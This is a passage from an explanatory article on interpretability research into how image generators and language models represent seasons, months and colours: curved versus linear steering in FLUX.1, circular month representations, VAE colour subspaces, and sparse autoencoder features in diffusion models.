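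FID compares two large sets of pictures by the mean and spread of the features that an image-recognition network finds in them. Here the second set consists of pictures that FLUX.1 generated when prompted directly for each stage, rather than the usual photographs. The drop from 47.9 to 28.6 therefore shows that the curve produced pictures more like the directly prompted ones, but not that they look more like real trees.

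The curve was also better on average in the other two settings. With four steps, directional CLIP rose from 0.086 to 0.149 and FID fell from 38.2 to 28.3. In FLUX.1-dev, directional CLIP rose from 0.053 to 0.110 and FID fell from 46.7 to 33.8. The researchers fitted the curve on one-step activations and reused it unchanged, so the advantage is not limited to one-step pictures.

The absolute scores are harder to judge. A directional CLIP score of 0.170 means the picture change is at about 80° to the text change, and 0.108 means about 84°, so both are nearly perpendicular to it. The study does not report this score for the directly prompted pictures, so we cannot tell how close 0.170 is to the best possible result.

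### The results for the seasons

The curve has a much smaller advantage for seasons than for most of the other concepts. These are the one-step results for the oak tree, starting from spring:

| Stage | Directional CLIP, line | Directional CLIP, curve | LPIPS, line | LPIPS, curve | Similarity to prompted picture, line | Similarity to prompted picture, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.231 | 0.256 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
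| Autumn | 0.155 | 0.098 | 0.193 | 0.342 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| Late winter | 0.184 | 0.215 | 0.303 | 0.414 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Deep winter | 0.194 | 0.303 | 0.370 | 0.558 | 0.890 | 0.934 |

The straight line scored higher on directional CLIP for summer and autumn, and the curve scored higher for both winters. Averaged over the four stages, the curve scored 0.162 and the line 0.144. This 13% gain was proportionally the smallest of the ten concepts, compared with 58% over all ten. For weather, the curve scored higher at every stage from haze to a black storm and also changed the pictures less.

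For the oak tree, the curve changed the pictures more at every stage, with an average LPIPS of 0.393 compared with 0.274 for the line. At least some of the extra change was probably appropriate, because a tree in deep winter should look very different from one in spring, and the curve's winter trees were more similar to those FLUX.1 generates when prompted for winter. The study does not report the LPIPS between directly prompted spring and winter pictures from the same seed, which would be a useful comparison.

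Whether the line or the curve worked better for autumn depends on the measure. The line moved the picture more clearly in the direction of the text, but the curve produced a picture closer to a directly prompted autumn tree. A curve had seemed most likely to help with autumn because autumn is in the middle of the sequence.

With more denoising steps, the curve scored higher on directional CLIP at every stage:

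| Stage | 4 steps, line | 4 steps, curve | FLUX.1-dev, line | FLUX.1-dev, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Autumn | 0.092 | 0.122 | 0.069 | 0.087 |
| Late winter | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.133 | 0.207 |
| Deep winter | 0.113 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.223 |

With four steps, the curve also changed the picture less than the line did, as measured by LPIPS, at every stage except deep winter. In FLUX.1-dev, it changed the autumn picture far less, 0.150 compared with 0.387, but changed both winter pictures more.

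Small differences in these tables may be noise. The study gives no error bars, but the spring rows provide a rough check. Neither method had changed those pictures, so the two rows should have identical scores. Their one-step similarities to directly prompted spring pictures were 0.974 and 0.972. For beards, the unchanged pictures scored 0.927 and 0.907. The four-step result for summer is therefore best treated as a tie, but the deep winter differences are large and go in the same direction in all three settings.

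### How far the stages lie from the line

Steering scores depend on CLIP and on the choice of strength, so Butt and colleagues also measured the bend directly. Using 700 seeds, they averaged the activations for each stage and drew a line from the first stage to the last. On the remaining seeds, they measured how much of the step from the first stage to each middle stage pointed away from that line. A value of 0 means the step lies along the line, and 1 means it is at right angles to it. Every middle stage in every concept scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

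The paper refers to a formula for the 0.7 figure but does not print it, and its description could mean two things. Suppose the step from spring to autumn has length 1. If 0.7 is a share of the length, autumn lies 0.7 away from the line, and the distance along the line is √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71 by the Pythagorean theorem. If 0.7 is a share of the squared length, which the paper calls energy, 30% of the energy lies along the line, and the distance along the line is √0.3 = 0.55.

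| A value of 0.7 is a share of the | Length along the line | Energy along the line |
|---|---|---|
| length | 0.71 | 51% |
| energy | 0.55 | 30% |

The name "residual norm" suggests a length, but the correction for noise uses energies, and the researchers' conclusion that at most 30% of the step lies along the line also fits an energy. The stages are not in a straight line on either reading, but the bend is considerably sharper if the residual norm is an energy.

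The value also depends on the size of the step. Suppose spring is at (0, 0), deep winter at (10, 0) and summer at (0, 1). Summer gets the maximum value of 1, although it is only a tenth as far from the line as deep winter is from spring. An oak has green leaves in both spring and summer, so a high value for summer could come from a small deviation.

Another measurement suggests a gentler bend. The best straight line through the fitted curve accounted for about 75% of the curve's variation for curly hair and 86% for facial expressions, both of which the researchers describe as clearly bent. They give no figure for seasons. The results of the two tests can differ without contradicting each other because this one measures the fitted curve, while the previous one measures the average activations. The curve may also be smoother than the path through the averages.

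The curve fits better than the line but still misses much of the change between stages. In one-step generation, it left 47% of the squared change unexplained, compared with 62% for the line. With four steps, the figures were 45% and 49%. The curve may miss so much partly because sky, grass and branches change in different ways, while the model has to place all of them on one curve.

### Other explanations for a bend

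The stages can deviate far from the line without forming a smooth curve. If the generator stored the five stages as unrelated points, each equally far from all the others, then spring, autumn and deep winter would form an equilateral triangle. The step from spring to autumn would be at 60° to the step from spring to deep winter, and the measure would be 0.87 if it is a share of length or 0.75 if it is a share of energy. Both values are above the 0.7 that most of the middle stages exceed, so the measure alone cannot distinguish a curve from five isolated clusters.

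A smooth curve can pass through any five points. Testing the fit on new seeds shows that the stages keep their positions from one picture to another, but it doesn't show that the points between them are meaningful. A better test would leave autumn out when fitting the curve, then check whether autumn lies on it.

Butt and colleagues also fitted the curve and the line on only the first three stages, then steered to all five. On average, the curve scored 0.110 on directional CLIP and the line 0.050, with FIDs of 61.7 and 89.1. The curve therefore contains some information about stages it was not fitted on, although its pictures were much less like the image generator's own than when it was fitted on all five. The published examples show hair and decorated cakes. The study gives no separate result for seasons, where the curve would have to lead to snow after being fitted on only spring, summer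 and autumn.

A plot can show a curve even when the underlying scale is straight. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives and obtained two horseshoes, one for each party. They propose that the members of a party lie along a simple political scale, but that only the distances between similar members are informative, because beyond some point everyone is about equally different. They model this with a dissimilarity of 1 − exp(−d), where d is the true distance on the scale. This dissimilarity grows with d at first and then levels off, which is enough to bend a straight scale into a horseshoe in the plot.

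The same could happen with an oak tree if spring resembles summer and summer resembles autumn, but spring is about as different from autumn as from deep winter. The activations would still lie off a straight line, so a fixed vector would miss the middle stages. However, the horseshoe would result from how similarity between pictures levels off, and would not show that the network uses a curved scale in its computations.

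A linear probe can also work well when the path through the seasons bends. In the invented example, the first number rises from 0 in spring to 4 in deep winter, so a probe that uses only this number puts all five stages in order. But increasing the first number alone never leads from spring to autumn, because the second number must change too. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, found that one straight axis was nearly enough to rank faces by age in seven image encoders. On one set of photographs, the rank correlation with true age was 0.86 for a straight axis and 0.88 for a small nonlinear network. Ranking pictures from summery to wintry along a straight axis therefore doesn't show that steering along the same axis works well.

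### What one tree can and cannot settle

The results count against a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all the stages of a concept lie on one line. A weaker version allows a different vector for each pair of seasons, as long as that vector points the same way in every scene. Five stages on a bent path are consistent with this weaker version. In the invented example, the vector from spring to autumn is (2, 4) for every b, so adding it always turns spring into autumn. A full comparison would therefore include a separate contrast vector for each stage as well as the single line and the curve.

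All the season pictures in the study show an oak in an open field, so the study also cannot show whether a season vector or curve works for other scenes. The oak curve could partly describe how leaves change. A researcher could test this by using the oak curve to steer pictures of a street from the same generator, or by fitting a second curve to street pictures and comparing the two.

The measurements come from one block, and the path could be straighter or more bent in other blocks. The curve transferred successfully from FLUX.1-schnell to FLUX.1-dev, but these models are closely related, so the result may not extend to generators with other text encoders or training data.

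Butt and colleagues put late winter before deep winter, so their five stages are closer to a scale from mild to severe than to the calendar. The penalty in the loss function pushes the coordinates into this order. The sequence also ends at deep winter, so no training pair represents the return from winter to spring, and a coordinate that has to keep rising cannot come back to its starting point.

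## Do the four seasons form a circle?

The seasons form a circle on the calendar because winter leads back to spring. Whether a network also arranges them in a circle depends on how similar its activations are for each pair of seasons. With only four seasons, we can work out the possible shapes by hand.

### When four seasons make a square

Suppose the activations for the four seasons all have length 1, and measure the similarity of two seasons by the dot product of their activations. Each season has similarity a to its two neighbours and b to the opposite season:

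| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | a | b | a |
| Summer | a | 1 | a | b |
| Autumn | b | a | 1 | a |
| Winter | a | b | a | 1 |

Each row is the row above, shifted one place to the right. Principal component analysis looks for the eigenvectors of such a table, which are patterns across the seasons. The eigenvalue of a pattern measures how much of the activations it accounts for. Every table of this form has the same four patterns:

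| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue | a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | a = b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 2a + b | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − b | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − b | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 2a + b | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The first pattern is what all four seasons have in common, and subtracting their average removes it. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the other three eigenvalues add up to 1.9, and the two middle patterns account for 95% of this (1.8). These two patterns put spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67), which are the corners of a square. The last pattern moves spring and autumn 0.16 above the plane of this square and summer and winter 0.16 below it, so the four points lie almost flat.

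If a = b, the three remaining eigenvalues are equal, so every season is equally far from every other and the four points form a tetrahedron. This is the shape of four separate categories, and it does not place autumn between summer and winter. A loop requires neighbouring seasons to be more similar than opposite ones.

The similarities between real seasons may be less regular. Suppose spring and autumn have a similarity of 0.7 because both are mild, summer and winter have a similarity of 0, and neighbouring seasons still have a similarity of 0.5. The eigenvalue is then 1 for the contrast between summer and winter but only 0.3 for the contrast between spring and autumn. Spring and autumn move close together, so the square becomes a bent line from summer to winter. A generator that arranged its pictures mainly by temperature would produce this shape.

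The shape also determines how steering has to work. On the square, the step from spring to summer is (−0.67, 0.67), and the step from autumn to winter is the opposite, (0.67, −0.67), so adding one fixed vector cannot advance every season to the next. A 90° rotation can, including from winter to spring.

### Why text puts the months in a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why language models so often arrange the months in a circle. They start with word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The training data amount to a large table with roughly this entry for words i and j:

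log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is how often the two words occur close together, and P(i) P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings reproduce the main patterns in this table.

In text from Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. April is related to June much as October is to December. The rows for the months are therefore shifted copies of each other, as in the table for four seasons, and the patterns are waves. If t is the date as a fraction of the year, the coordinates of a month are

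√λ₁ cos(2πt), √λ₁ sin(2πt), √λ₂ cos(4πt), √λ₂ sin(4πt), …

up to a common factor. The first pair goes round once a year and has the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, so a plot of the two main components shows a circle. Later pairs go round more often and add ripples. For the four seasons, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are the once-a-year pair, while (1, −1, 1, −1) is a wave that repeats twice a year. For historical years, which do not repeat, the same theory gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings and inside large language models.

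They then deleted all the information about which months appear near each other and computed the embeddings again. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The analysis left out May, which is also a verb.) The reason is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable t, the time of year:

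P(word | t) = P(word) · (1 + g(t − t_word))

Here t_word is the date at which the word is most common, and g is largest at zero and decreases equally on both sides. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Because many words carry information about the date, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the main patterns. This resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, which requires that many parts of the data each reveal the hidden variable.

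Karkada and colleagues tested the theory only on text, but it could also apply to pictures, with snow, blossom, coats and low sun in place of the seasonal words. A network that learned which of these signs go together might form a loop without any labels. The symmetry is less plausible for pictures, because equal steps in the calendar do not produce equal changes in how a scene looks. Trees look much the same from June to August and change quickly in October.

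Their result still matters for text-to-image generators because the text encoder is a language model and may already arrange the vectors for "January" to "December" in a circle. Even if it does, the image network may not preserve that circle.

### Months and weekdays inside language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, describes the best-known circles. They found that language models place the seven weekdays in order around one circle and the twelve months around another. The points formed one cluster for each day or month, with nothing in between. To test whether the weekday circle could also represent times in between, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday, which suggested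 that the model represents time on a continuous scale.

The curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to activations in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays and months were closed loops. The table shows how well distances between activations matched distances between the model's answers to questions such as "What is four months after January?", and how far steering moved the answers away from those the model normally gives. Each answer is a set of probabilities for all twelve months.

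| | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with answers, distance along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with answers, straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Departure from normal answers, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Departure from normal answers, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also tried the reverse, choosing a smooth path through the model's normal answers, such as from August to December, and searching for activations that would produce it. In the test on months, these activations followed the fitted loop with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the months affects the model's answers. But the researchers gave their program the order of the months and specified that December joins up with January, so they assumed that the curve was closed.

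Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They trained a network on the differences between the model's answers, without specifying which months were neighbours or whether the sequence formed a loop. In tests on the months, this reduced the departure from normal answers by a factor of 2.4 compared with earlier methods. Describing a plot, they also remark that the summer months lie closer together than the winter months, but they give no measurement. If this is right, the months are unevenly spaced around the circle, and rotating by a fixed angle would cover more of the calendar in summer than in winter.

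A model can also have a circle without using it for the task it seems suited to. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August with the mechanism it uses to add ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating halfway round the circle of months. The relevant features repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 units, which suits decimal arithmetic, and none repeats every 12. An image generator could likewise have a circle of seasons in its activations but use other information to draw its trees.

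### A ring or seven spokes?

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, whether the space between two weekdays on the circle means anything. A fitted curve fills that space even if the model never uses it.

First, the researchers moved the activation for a weekday around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect changed little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays, so the response looked like a staircase. The regions of low sensitivity also extended from each weekday towards and away from the centre of the ring. The response was much smoother when the researchers steered at layer 28, close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at that layer, which may explain why their transitions looked continuous.

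The next experiment tested the time of day with prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times and seven days. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Times did shift the activation slightly around the ring, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by 6.3° at most, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday halfway towards its neighbour. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large step along the early-late direction, which lies outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

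Uncertainty about the day also leaves the gaps between days empty. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed on one day's spoke but moved towards the centre. When both days were equally likely, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues took almost 50,000 web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday. The activations for any one weekday were widely scattered. The researchers then swapped the other six weekdays into each excerpt and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter within a weekday fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters. The text before the weekday had mostly shifted all seven weekdays in the same way, without turning the ring.

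These tests make a continuous weekday scale unlikely in this model, but they are weaker evidence against a continuous scale for seasons. A weekday changes at midnight, and its name is a single word that the model has to predict. Part of the staircase came from the weekday words in the output, but some of it remained when the researchers excluded them. Seasons change gradually, and people write about early spring and late autumn. A picture of a tree also has to show a particular amount of foliage, so the space between two seasons would be more useful to an image generator than to a language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing continuous concepts next, such as colour.

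### How separate features can make a ring

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a ring is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, although rings are often taken as evidence against it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns texts into vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where each feature has its own fixed direction. From the dictionary's 131,072 features, they picked out twelve that respond to months.

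They then gave the model all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and recorded how strongly each date activated the 12 features. Principal component analysis of these 12 numbers per date reproduced the curved arrangement found by the same analysis of the full 3,072-number vectors. This analysis of the 12 numbers ignored the features' directions, so the shape came only from which features were active together.

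The four seasons show how this can happen. Suppose a network has one feature per season, and all four directions are at right angles. A picture of spring activates the spring feature with strength 1, the summer and winter features with strength 0.5, and the autumn feature not at all. The other seasons follow the same scheme:

| Picture | Spring feature | Summer feature | Autumn feature | Winter feature |
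|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Subtracting the average from these four points leaves a perfectly flat square. The network contains only straight directions, and the loop comes from the overlap between neighbouring seasons.

Peng and colleagues chose the twelve features by inspection, so the experiment shows that separate month features are enough to produce the shape, but not whether later computation depends on the features or on the position around the ring. A sparse autoencoder may also split a continuous ring into pieces because it can use only a few features at a time. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) maps which dictionary unit dominates each part of the ring of months.

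To steer the model from one season to another, a researcher should rotate the activation if the season is a position on a ring, or turn one feature down and another up if the season consists of overlapping features. In the table, going from spring to summer subtracts 0.5 from each of the spring and winter features and adds 0.5 to each of the summer and autumn features, which has the same effect as a rotation. The two methods give different results at points between the seasons, where the features may overlap in some other way.

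### Calendars that designers built into image models

Some image models do have a circular calendar, because their designers put it there. Shatwell, Swetha and Shah (2026), in *TIGER*, trained a system to estimate where and when a photograph was taken and to find a picture of the same place at another time. It learned from 4.5 million webcam images. The system divides time into 12 months and 24 hours, which gives 288 classes, and treats both as cycles. Together, two cycles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with the month running one way round and the hour the other. The distance between two times is

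√(d_month² + d_hour²), where d = min(|Δ|, 1 − |Δ|)

and Δ is the difference as a fraction of a full cycle. December and January are 11/12 of a year apart if you count forwards from January, but d_month is only 1/12. During training, a wrong answer costs less if it is close to the right one on this torus. A circular arrangement of months in the finished system would therefore reflect the training target.

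A generator can similarly receive a circle as part of its input. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) describes a method for drawing clocks that show a requested time. The method converts the angles of the hands into a periodic code and inserts this code into the prompt as extra vectors. The webcam GAN by Härkönen and colleagues also received a circular input, the date encoded as a sine and a cosine.

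Because the seasons are reversed between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres, Shatwell and colleagues balanced their test pictures between the two. July in Norway and July in Patagonia share a place on a loop of months but lie on opposite sides of a loop of seasons.

### The colour wheel, a loop that image models learn

Image models do learn one loop without labels. It is in the compressed image of the VAE, and its points stand for hues. In 2025, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, passed 300 pictures of a single uniform colour through the encoder of Stable Diffusion. The encoder produces four numbers per position, and they averaged these over each picture. Three principal components accounted for 54.6%, 31.7% and 13.5% of the variation. The first mostly followed brightness, with a correlation of 0.72. In the plane of the other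 two, the hues lay in a circle. The circular correlation between the angle in this plane and the true hue was −0.69, so the order was recognisable but the spacing was uneven. (The minus sign only means that the two angles run in opposite directions.)

The result was cleaner in a newer model. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 solid colours with the VAE of FLUX.1, and three components accounted for all the variation. Plotted on these components, the colours form two cones joined at the base. Lightness runs along the axis from one tip to the other, hue is the angle around the axis, and saturation is the distance from it. The VAEs of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image had a similar arrangement.

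Pach and colleagues also showed that they could use the loop to control the colours in a picture. They moved the unfinished image towards a target colour early in generation, at step 9 of 50, without changing the prompt. On a standard test that asks for objects in a given colour, this raised the share of correct pictures from 9% to 72%, compared with 79% when the prompt named the colour. It was also better than prompting at matching precise hues, with an average error of 8° rather than 24° for plain pictures.

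Uniform pictures contain no shapes, however, so *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied natural photographs with five VAEs, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. The team added the same amount to one channel at every position and decoded the result. Small amounts changed only the colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures. Arias and colleagues had already found that one of the two channels that carry most of the hue also carries shape. On a scale where all four channels recover 100% of the structure of grey test patterns, that channel alone recovered 56%.

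A VAE's loop of hues is easier to explain than a generator's loop of seasons would be. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and in this three-dimensional space the hues form a circle around the line of greys from black to white. A VAE learns to reproduce pixels, so preserving this circle should help it. Santamaria and colleagues add that natural photographs vary mainly along one axis of brightness and two axes of opposed colours, and that an efficient encoder should recover these axes. Pixels contain no such circle of seasons, so a network would have to build one from how snow, leaves and light occur together.

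### Why a palette is not a season

Although people associate each season with certain colours, the colours of a typical park do not go round the colour wheel during the year. The park is green in spring and summer, so those two seasons share nearly the same hue. In autumn it moves a short way round the wheel to orange. In winter it turns white and grey, which have no hue and lie on the axis through the centre of the wheel, and then it returns to green.

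The same colours also appear for other reasons. A ripe wheat field is golden in July, a fir forest is green in January, and a wall can be white in any season. Shifting the colours of a summer beach towards orange gives a sunset or a tinted photograph, but it would not add other signs of autumn, such as people wearing coats.

A good colour edit also leaves shapes alone. In experiments by Pach and colleagues, the outlines of objects before and after an edit of the whole picture overlapped by 88% on average, compared with 60% when they changed the colour through the prompt. This is useful when a user wants a blue teddy bear, but a winter edit has to turn leafy branches into bare twigs. The colour loop could make the light grey and the ground white, but something else must change the tree's shape.

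### How to test for a loop in an image generator

No published study seems to have tested directly whether an image generator arranges the seasons or months in a loop. The oak-tree experiment by Butt and colleagues comes closest, but its sequence ran from spring to deep winter without returning to spring. A suitable test could combine the methods used on language models with pictures for every month.

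A test for a circle should use months because four seasons are too few. Four points can be joined into a closed loop in only three different orders, so the right one would turn up by chance a third of the time. Twelve months can be joined in almost 20 million orders. If the shortest loop through the twelve months' average activations followed the calendar, it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

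The researcher would write prompts such as "a street in Oslo in January" for all twelve months and for perhaps twenty places, including streets, fields, gardens and beaches. Each set of twelve pictures should share a seed, and any program that rewrites prompts should be off. At several blocks, the researcher would record the activations of the image patches and subtract the average for each set, as in the oak-tree experiment. A table of similarities between the months would then distinguish the main possibilities:

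| Similarities between months | Shape |
|---|---|
| They depend only on the gap, and December is as close to January as June is to July | loop |
| They fall with the gap, but one pair of neighbouring months is far apart | open curve with a break at that point |
| April is close to October, and January is far from July | bent line from cold to warm |
| All pairs are about equally similar | separate categories |

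The steps from February to March and from March to April need particular attention because the open sequence for the oak tree left them out. The researcher could fit a closed curve without the March pictures, then check whether March lies on it between February and April. Fitting the curve to some places and testing it on others would show whether streets and fields share a loop.

A loop could still come from the names of the months, which the text encoder probably already arranges in a circle. Prompts set in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed, can help test this. "July in Patagonia" should lie near "January in Norway" if the image network represents the season, but near "July in Norway" if it only passes on the name of the month. A researcher could also add some noise to real photographs with known dates, run them through the generator with an empty prompt, and check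 whether their activations fall in the right places on the loop.

Steering would then test whether the generator uses the loop. The researcher would start with a February picture, rotate its activation around the loop in 30° steps, and generate a new picture from the same seed after each step. If the generator uses the loop, the snow should melt, buds should appear, the trees should come into leaf, and the picture should return to February after twelve steps. If the picture hardly changes for several steps and then jumps, the generator has separate states like the weekday spokes. The researcher would also need to compare each result with a copy of the original picture recoloured to match the new month, because a change of palette alone could lead a classifier to assign that month.

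## Can season features be found without naming them first?

A researcher has to write "winter" in a prompt to compute a winter vector for a current generator, so this approach finds only concepts that someone thought to name. With GANs, researchers also found directions first and named them afterwards. In diffusion models, they usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features without labels.

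### How a sparse autoencoder takes a patch apart

A common version computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation of one image patch and b is a learned offset. Each row of W_enc produces a score for one feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ reconstructs the activation as a sum of at most k directions. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², with a small extra term that reactivates features that have stopped responding.

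Suppose an activation has three numbers, the dictionary has five features and k = 2. The patch shows snow on a tree trunk, with x = (5, 4, 1.5) and b = (1, 1, 1), so x − b = (4, 3, 0.5). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder:

| Feature | Direction | Score | Value in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Bark | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Low sun | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 2 | 0 |
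| Sky | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaves | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The rebuilt patch is 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1) = (5, 4, 1), which differs from the original by only 0.5 in the third number. Any of these directions, such as the one for snow, can serve as a steering vector.

People named the features in the table by looking at the pictures in which each one is strongest. Training only requires an accurate reconstruction from a few features, so the dictionary will contain a season feature only if one helps with that.

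### The first dictionaries for image generators

*One-Step is Enough* introduced the method to text-to-image research in 2024, using SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers chose four of the 11 blocks that receive the prompt and trained a separate dictionary for each, using 384 million patches from 1.5 million prompts. Each patch has 1,280 numbers, and each dictionary has 5,120 features. Reconstructions using ten features per patch accounted for 59% to 74% of the variation, depending on the block.

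Pictures that strongly activated the same feature were more alike than random pictures. In the block that sets the composition, their average CLIP similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random pictures. For that block, the language model GPT-4o also wrote a caption for each feature, and the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to each caption. On average, the feature was active in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for a random baseline. So a feature captioned "snow" could respond almost only to snow and still miss many snowy pictures.

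The researchers tested whether features affect the picture by generating pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether they named a pig or a bunny. A program found the features that were most active in the pig, added them to the bunny's activations and subtracted the bunny's own features. Across 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit, this worked better than transferring single neurons or whole activations, except for deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

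Edits to colour, material, background and style relied most on features from one block, while edits to objects and pose relied most on features from another. Changing the season needs both kinds of edit. Since each block has its own dictionary, winter would probably have at least one feature in each of the two blocks.

The researchers also trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on layer 18's update in FLUX.1-schnell, the same update in which Butt and colleagues found that the five stages of their oak tree did not lie on a straight line. Running the oak pictures through this dictionary would show which features change from spring to deep winter.

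### What the published features contain

The researchers published captions for 20 of the 5,120 features in the composition block, the first ten and the last ten, which amount to a random sample. The captions include kitchen interiors, brooches, sneakers and "Indoor plants and greenery", but no season, snow or autumn leaves. The closest to winter are "Athletic outerwear, particularly zippered sporty jackets" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", which describe things people wear or make in any season.

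This sample is too small to show that season features are missing. If 1% of this block's features (about 51) concerned seasons, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them 82% of the time.

Snow appears in the prompts that activate some features from the style block, but only as background. One feature, for tiger texture, responds strongly to "A white tiger with blue eyes standing in the snow", and also to a mural of a tiger and to a tiger next to a bottle. Another responds to a lion in the snow, a lion in the grass and two lions with flowers on their backs. Someone who saw only the first picture for either feature could label it "snow". The feature closest to winter light responds to sun glare, over mountains and trees in one picture and behind a bride and groom in another, so it is not specific to winter.

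None of the dictionary studies set out to find seasons. *One-Step is Enough* provides an online interactive editor for its features, and recommends looking for a feature by generating a picture that should contain it and checking which features are active. For winter, this would mean generating separate pictures of a snowy field, a bare street tree and a person in a coat, and looking for features that are active in all three.

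### When layout, content and style become fixed

A one-step generator cannot show when the season enters a picture. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps. They trained a separate dictionary of 5,120 features for each of three blocks at the first, middle and last steps.

The features were named using image-recognition programs instead of a language model. The programs outlined every object in 40,000 generated pictures. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active matched the area inside the object's outline with a score above 0.5. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. This method suits a feature for snow but not one for winter as a whole. If a winter feature were active over the entire picture and snow covered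 40% of it, the score would be 0.4, and the feature would not be named after snow or any object that covered less of the picture.

Tinaz and colleagues used the named features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. In the first step, when the model's output still shows nothing recognisable, the predictions for the middle block already scored about 0.26 for overlap with the finished picture, the score two outlines of equal size get if they share about 41% of their area. The predictions improved until the middle of the process and then levelled off.

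They then tried to change the picture at each stage. In one test, they tried to move an object, such as a bee or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings, or sea and sand at every position. They counted the second edit as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's description by any amount.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
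|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Moving the object worked well only in the early stage, given that it would be in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and edits in the final stage changed little except fine texture. The final stage still scored 78% because the measure was lenient and counted even a tiny rise.

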